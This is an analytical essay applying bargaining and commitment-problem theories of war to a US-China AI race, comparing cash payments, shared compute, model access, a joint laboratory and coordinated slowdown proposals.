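James Fearon made the idea central to the study of war in a 1995 article. War is costly, so there is almost always a settlement that both governments would prefer to fighting. Fearon argued that they sometimes fail to agree on one partly because governments bluff about their strength, and partly because a rising state cannot bind itself. It can offer its neighbour generous terms today, but the neighbour expects it to demand more once it is stronger, and may prefer to fight while the odds are still good. In 2006 Powell showed that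 several seemingly different explanations for war, including the advantage of striking first, are cases of the same problem. Each involves a large and rapid shift in power, which is what many people fear from advanced AI.

*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) gives a simple version. Two states divide a territory worth 1 in each of two periods, and if they fight, the winner keeps all of it from then on. Suppose the rising state has a 30% chance of winning a war now and a 70% chance in the next period, and that a war would cost the declining state 0.1. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 70% of the territory for two periods, minus the cost of war, or 1.3. If it waits, it can get at most 1 this period, when the rising state could give it the whole territory. In the next period the rising state has to offer it only 0.2, because a war would then give it a 30% chance of winning,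 minus the cost. Waiting therefore brings at most 1.2, so the declining state attacks even if its rival offers it the whole territory this period. When both periods count equally, this happens whenever the rising state's chance of winning would more than double.

A state that leads in AI faces the same limit. It can hand over only what it has today, which may be less than the trailing state stands to lose later.

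### Working back from the last payment

Suppose a leader promises three payments to a trailing state that stays out of the race. Most of the money comes last, because the leader will not have most of its AI wealth until it has won. The last column of the table shows what racing from each period onwards would be worth to the trailing state, counting both money and the chance of avoiding domination. This value declines over time because a state that has stopped racing falls further behind.

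| Period | Promised payment | Value of racing from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 1: the two states are close | 10 | 60 |
| 2: the leader is well ahead | 10 | 25 |
| 3: the leader is dominant | 100 | 0 |

The payments add up to 120, twice the 60 that the trailing state would get by racing from the start. But the leader has no reason to make the payment in period 3, when the trailing state can no longer hurt it. The trailing state foresees this in period 2, so it races for 25 instead of staying out for 10. In period 1 it can therefore expect 35 if it stays out now and races later, against 60 if it races from the start. It races throughout, and the leader doesn't get the safer race it was willing to pay for.

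This reasoning assumes a leader that keeps every dollar it can. A real leader might pay because its voters thought it owed the money, because it wanted other countries to trust it, or because 100 was little to a country that had won. The trailing state would stop racing in period 1 if it saw at least a 40% chance of receiving the last payment, since 10 + 10 + 40 makes 60. That is a lot of trust to place in a rival whose government may change several times before the money is due. The leader could promise a larger sum to make up for the doubt, but larger promises stop helping once the trailing state has most of what money can buy. The leader could also use threats to take back money it had already paid, and a dominated state couldn't prevent this.

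Paying everything at the start fails in the opposite way. If the leader pays 60 in period 1, the trailing state can keep the money and race anyway, which brings it 120. It could even spend the money on its AI programme. The leader expects this, so it does not pay.

Instalments avoid both problems if each one makes it worthwhile for the trailing state to stay out of the race for the time being. In the example, the leader would have to pay 35 in period 1 and 25 in period 2, each time after inspectors had confirmed that the trailing state was not racing. It would then owe nothing in period 3, when nobody would believe its promises. However, the leader has to find all the money before it has won. It could borrow, or hand over shares in its AI companies, whose prices already reflect the profits that investors expect. But a dominant leader could cancel the shares or tax away the dividends. Money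 deposited abroad would be safe only if the bank was beyond the leader's reach. In 2022, for example, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves.

### What a binding promise of peace would fix

Much of the fear of relative gains arises because nobody can hold the leader to a promise never to use force. In the example based on Powell's model, A turned down a profitable trade deal only because B could attack or threaten it afterwards, so A would sign if a promise of peace were binding. In the payout calculation, a binding promise would bring D (the loss from living under a dominant rival) close to zero, and an equal rival would settle for about 6% of the winner's wealth.

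The promise would have to cover covert interference as well as invasion, because a state with far better AI might break into its rival's networks, bribe its officials or turn its citizens against their government, and then deny it. Some governments might also mind coming second even if they were perfectly safe. A ruling party that has promised national greatness, for example, could lose support by living on a rival's payments. This concern for status would keep k, the weight on the gap in gains, above zero even if nobody could ever use force again.

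A lasting agreement may also be harder to reach. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that states have to agree on terms before they can enforce them. When states expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement is easier to enforce, as the neoliberals argued, but each state also has more to gain by holding out for better terms. An AI agreement could be hard to reach because its terms might settle the division of wealth for generations, so both governments would bargain hard. It could also be hard to enforce, because the trailing state might be able to punish violations for only a few years. Holding out would also use up the time in which neither side knows who will win.

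### Bargaining over power itself

Chadefaux thought the standard account didn't explain why a rising state wouldn't give up, in advance, some of the future strength that frightens its neighbour. In his model, states that can bargain over the resources that decide wars, as well as over territory, never fight, however large the shift in power would otherwise be. In the example, the rising state's chance of winning would otherwise rise from 30% to 70%. If it gives up enough weapons to hold that chance to 60%, and hands over the whole territory for the first period, the declining state gets 1.3 by waiting, the same as by fighting. If the rising state gave up more weapons, it could keep some of the territory.

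States do make bargains like this. Chadefaux mentions the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba, the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles, and the withdrawal of Indian and Pakistani troops from their border in 2002. He also cites the French prime minister René Viviani's order on 30 July 1914 for French troops to pull back 10 kilometres from the German border, but Germany declared war four days later. Some concessions of power are also easy to reverse. The victors of the First World War demilitarised the Rhineland in 1919, but German troops were back there by 1936.

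Chadefaux names several things that make such bargains difficult or impossible. A state that weakens itself to reassure one neighbour is also weaker against all the others. Domestic politics can obstruct a bargain, and bargaining can fail if one state cares more about the future than the other. The most important obstacle for AI is what he calls fungibility, meaning that the same resource can provide both wealth and power. His simplest model avoids this problem by assuming that cannons are useful only for war. But an AI model that can design weapons may also design medicines and write software, so a leading state that gave up the military advantage could lose much of the wealth it had hoped to share.

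### Keeping the threat to race

The leader could share knowledge instead of money. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager model this bargain in *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology. The trailing state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Stafford and Trager find that this can work even when the leader could not credibly promise cash, because the trailing state can still resume the race if the leader breaks its word.

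Suppose, for example, that a resumed race would set the leader back 12 a year, that racing is worth 6 a year to the trailing state, and that the leader gives it 8 a year not to race. Both are better off. If the leader pays in cash, the trailing state falls further behind, and a resumed race becomes less of a threat. The leader's loss from a race might fall to 9 in the second year and 6 in the third, when it would be less than the payment, so the leader stops paying. By then, racing may be worth only 2 a year to the trailing state. Over ten years, the trailing state gets a total of 32 from the payments and later racing, when it could have had 60 by racing all along. If the leader instead shares discoveries that keep the trailing state close behind, a resumed race would still set the leader back 12 in the third year, so the leader keeps sharing.

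Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards of being ahead are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. If the gap in the example were so large that the leader would lose only 3 a year by racing, the leader would not give up anything worth 8 to avoid a race. If the gap were so small that racing was worth 15 a year to the trailing state, the leader would rather race than pay that much. A very large gap may also make payment unnecessary. Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, notes that a state may drop out when it learns how far behind it is.

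According to Stafford and Trager, the bargain does not require perfect monitoring, which is important for a technology that is largely software. But it does require that the technology being shared be separate from the one being renounced. Nuclear power and nuclear weapons were hard to keep separate, as India's 1974 test showed. Separating civilian from military AI may be harder still, because a method that makes a medical model more accurate may do the same for a military one.

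It is hard to say whether the United States and China are the right distance apart. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower six months behind a leader and distinguishes this lag from how long the leader could halt and still be ahead. A follower with fewer chips, for example, might need a year to cover what took the leader six months. This catch-up time is the better guide to whether a trailing state's threat to restart its programme is serious. The threat could also vanish suddenly if AI began to speed up AI research, because a six-month lag might become overwhelming before the trailing state had restarted. Shared discoveries would then be no more reliable than cash.

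A threat to race can restrain companies as well as states. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that advance AI while safety research moves at its own fixed pace. In one stable pattern, the firm behind races, while the firm ahead goes a chosen distance beyond what is safe and then waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. The prospect of both racing later can give the firms a reason to hold back now. But at intermediate levels of danger, constant racing is also stable, and faster progress on safety does not rule it out. Preserving the trailing state's threat to race therefore makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

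### How the forms of sharing compare

The GovAI catalogue sorts benefits by stage of production. A rival would care more about whether the leading state could take a benefit back and how much the benefit would change the balance of power.

| Benefit | Can the leader take it back? | Effect on the power gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | It can stop future payments, but past ones are harder to recover | Small, unless the recipient can buy weapons that offset the leader's |
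| Access to models over the internet | Yes, on the same day | Small to moderate, depending on which uses the leader allows |
| Defensive technology | Not easily, though it can withhold updates | Narrows the gap by reducing the harm the leader can do |
| Computing power | Yes, if the data centre is in the leader's country; otherwise with difficulty | Large, if the recipient can train its own models |
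| Decision rights | Only if it is strong enough to ignore them | Large if binding, otherwise none |

Defensive technology looks like the best of these for a nervous recipient. Vaccines against engineered diseases, or software without security holes, would lower D directly and give the recipient little to attack with. But some defensive technology can also help an attacker. Missile defence can make a first strike more tempting, because it might stop the few missiles the other side has left to retaliate with. Telling a rival about a flaw in common encryption would let it repair its own systems and break into everybody else's. The recipient would also have to check that the leader had not built in a backdoor, which was China's stated worry about the H20 chip.

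Computing power would do more to keep a trailing state in contention. A leader might agree to share it if the chips could enforce limits on their use. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines agreements that rely on such chips, and judges an agreement mainly by how much the first state to break it would improve its chance of winning the race. In the previous payout calculation, with D at 2, winning was better than losing by 2.75. A violation that raised a state's chance of winning by 5 percentage points would be worth about 0.14 to it, and one that raised the chance by 20 points would be worth 0.55. If the added danger from restarting the race were equivalent to a loss of 0.3, the state would commit only the larger violation. By this measure, a fairly even split of computing power could be stable as long as neither side could quickly build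 or seize much more.

Access to models is the easiest benefit to withdraw. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for anyone who was not an American national. The company could not check the nationality of all its users, so it shut the models off for everyone, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a summary of an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. The department then relaxed the controls, and by 1 July Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

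The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Anthropic said the government was concerned about ways to get around the models' safeguards, and that the weaknesses were minor and common in other companies' models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests that the order was probably based on a 2018 export-control law, and calls its breadth unprecedented because it covered foreigners living in the United States. IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) reports that users in Europe lost access along with everyone else, which showed how much foreign organisations depended on American software.

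None of these users had broken an agreement. A trailing state would have to worry that a safety scare, or a quarrel between the leader's government and a company, could end its access even if relations between the two countries were good. The shutdown lasted less than three weeks and affected a commercial service that no treaty protected. A government might hesitate longer before breaking a formal promise to a nuclear power. But a trailing state that had closed its own AI programme could lose a great deal in three weeks if its hospitals or air defences ran on the leader's models.

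American control over new models has tightened since. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the official framework for releasing models is voluntary in name only. The administration has not published the framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it is still unclear whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments. An American president who promised China access to the best models might first have to change American rules, and a successor could change them back.

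### Proposals that share control

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose removing the race by giving both countries the same technology at the same time. They think countries would be much less willing to accept mutual disarmament for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they would lose medicines and economic growth along with the weapons. Sharing requires them to give up little, since a model is computer code and its owner still has it after it is copied. But if the countries only promised to share, either could secretly build a better model and hand over an inferior one.

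Goldstein and Salib's solution is a joint laboratory that stays ahead of all others. It might begin as a merger of a leading American company and a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, with both governments directing their AI investment to it. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split the computing power for running the models about equally. Otherwise, Goldstein and Salib note, one country could run 10,000 times as many copies as the other, and having an identical model would do little to reassure the country with fewer copies.

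An equal split of the chips would help a trailing state more than any payout could. If each country had its half on its own soil, neither could cut the other off, and each could continue alone if the laboratory broke up. If most of the chips were in the United States, China would again have to rely on a promise. The laboratory would also reduce secret development, but a country that hid enough chips and its best researchers could still try to get ahead. The two governments would therefore need to watch each other's data centres about as closely as they would under a mutual pause.

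AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China slow AI development together. In its Plan A scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In their introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the scenario, Rodriguez and Cox describe a verified deal to ban runaway "intelligence explosions", in which AI improves itself very quickly. The two countries would spend about a decade making AI safe and spreading its power widely, and would keep the process reversible. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, calls a joint regulatory regime the plan's linchpin.

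Plan A offers China time to catch up, which no payout does. China would not have to trust a dominant leader, because there would be none for ten years. For the same reason, the plan would require much more of the United States. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China would also gain access to algorithms, so Washington may refuse the plan, while Beijing would refuse one that preserved the American lead. The research organisation Forethought has also criticised the plan for empowering China.

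Friedman reports that individual authors who support Plan A give it a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and that in their analysis, the agreement has about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk were constant, it would be about 6% a year. Each country would have to plan for a collapse, and the better-prepared country would gain more from one.

MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposes offering rivals much less. A panel of experts would use technical benchmarks to judge when an intelligence explosion had begun. The United States would commit in advance to stop developing its most advanced AI for one month at that point and to hold an international convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal American models. The delegates would help draft treaties on matters such as AI safety, new weapons and the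 resources of outer space. MacAskill expects the United States would probably still have the final say.

For a trailing state, the most useful part of MacAskill's proposal is the timing. He wants the convention to meet before one country is far more powerful than the rest, while threats to withhold essential equipment, or even to retaliate with nuclear weapons, could still influence that country. He considers the objection that the treaties would be unenforceable because the United States would soon have all the power. He answers that it might keep its word anyway, particularly if that meant giving up only a small part of an enormous gain, and that the treaties could include their own means of enforcement, such as moving further development into an international project. The promise to keep paying in period 3 also depends on the leader's goodwill, but an international project would not, provided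 the other members had real control over the chips and the models before the leader became dominant.

The pause would also last only a month, so the United States would give up little if its lead were longer than that. This makes the proposal easier for Washington to accept. China would get a hearing and the pause, but no guarantee that it would be any safer afterward.

### What the leader would fear

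The leader has relative-gains concerns too. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, because AI may soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of power among nations. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view, but many American officials share it. To them, a joint laboratory would look like giving away the lead. Suppose that racing would bring the leader $900 and the trailing state $50, while a joint laboratory would bring each of them $500. By choosing the laboratory, the leader would give up $400 and its entire $850 lead. If it valued each dollar of that lead at even 20 cents, it would count losing the lead as a further loss of $170, for a total of $570.

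The trailing state also has a commitment problem. If it received the leader's discoveries, or half of the leader's computing power, it could not prove that it would never use them to pull ahead. Stafford and Trager's bargain holds because the trailing state can still race, but the leader may refuse to sign for that same reason.

The payout formula shows when the two fears rule out a deal. Suppose again that D is 2 for whichever state ends up dominated, that racing adds no extra danger, and that the leader offers 20% of its eventual wealth. A trailing state that thinks it has an even chance of winning will stop racing only if the deal also removes at least 39% of D, which might be done through defensive technology, chips or a veto. Suppose also that the leader would lose 1 by removing all of D, because it would then face a much stronger rival, and proportionally less by removing part of it.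 A leader that thinks it has an 80% chance of winning would agree to remove up to 54% of D, so a deal is possible, but one that puts its chance at 90% would agree to remove only about a quarter. Once the leader puts its chance above about 85%, it would remove less of D than the trailing state needs, and no deal satisfies both governments.

An even chance and an 85% chance cannot both be right. If the two governments agreed on the odds, both would prefer some bargain in this example to racing. But each has reason to keep its best models secret and to exaggerate its progress to get better terms. Soviet secrecy was one reason American officials expected their atomic monopoly to last longer than it did.

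If both governments thought that racing added a danger worth 0.3, the trailing state would need the deal to remove only 24% of D, and a leader 90% sure of winning would agree to remove up to 56%. A leader that did not share this fear would see little reason to give up so much of its lead. The trailing state would have no use for a promise of safety that the leader was free to break.
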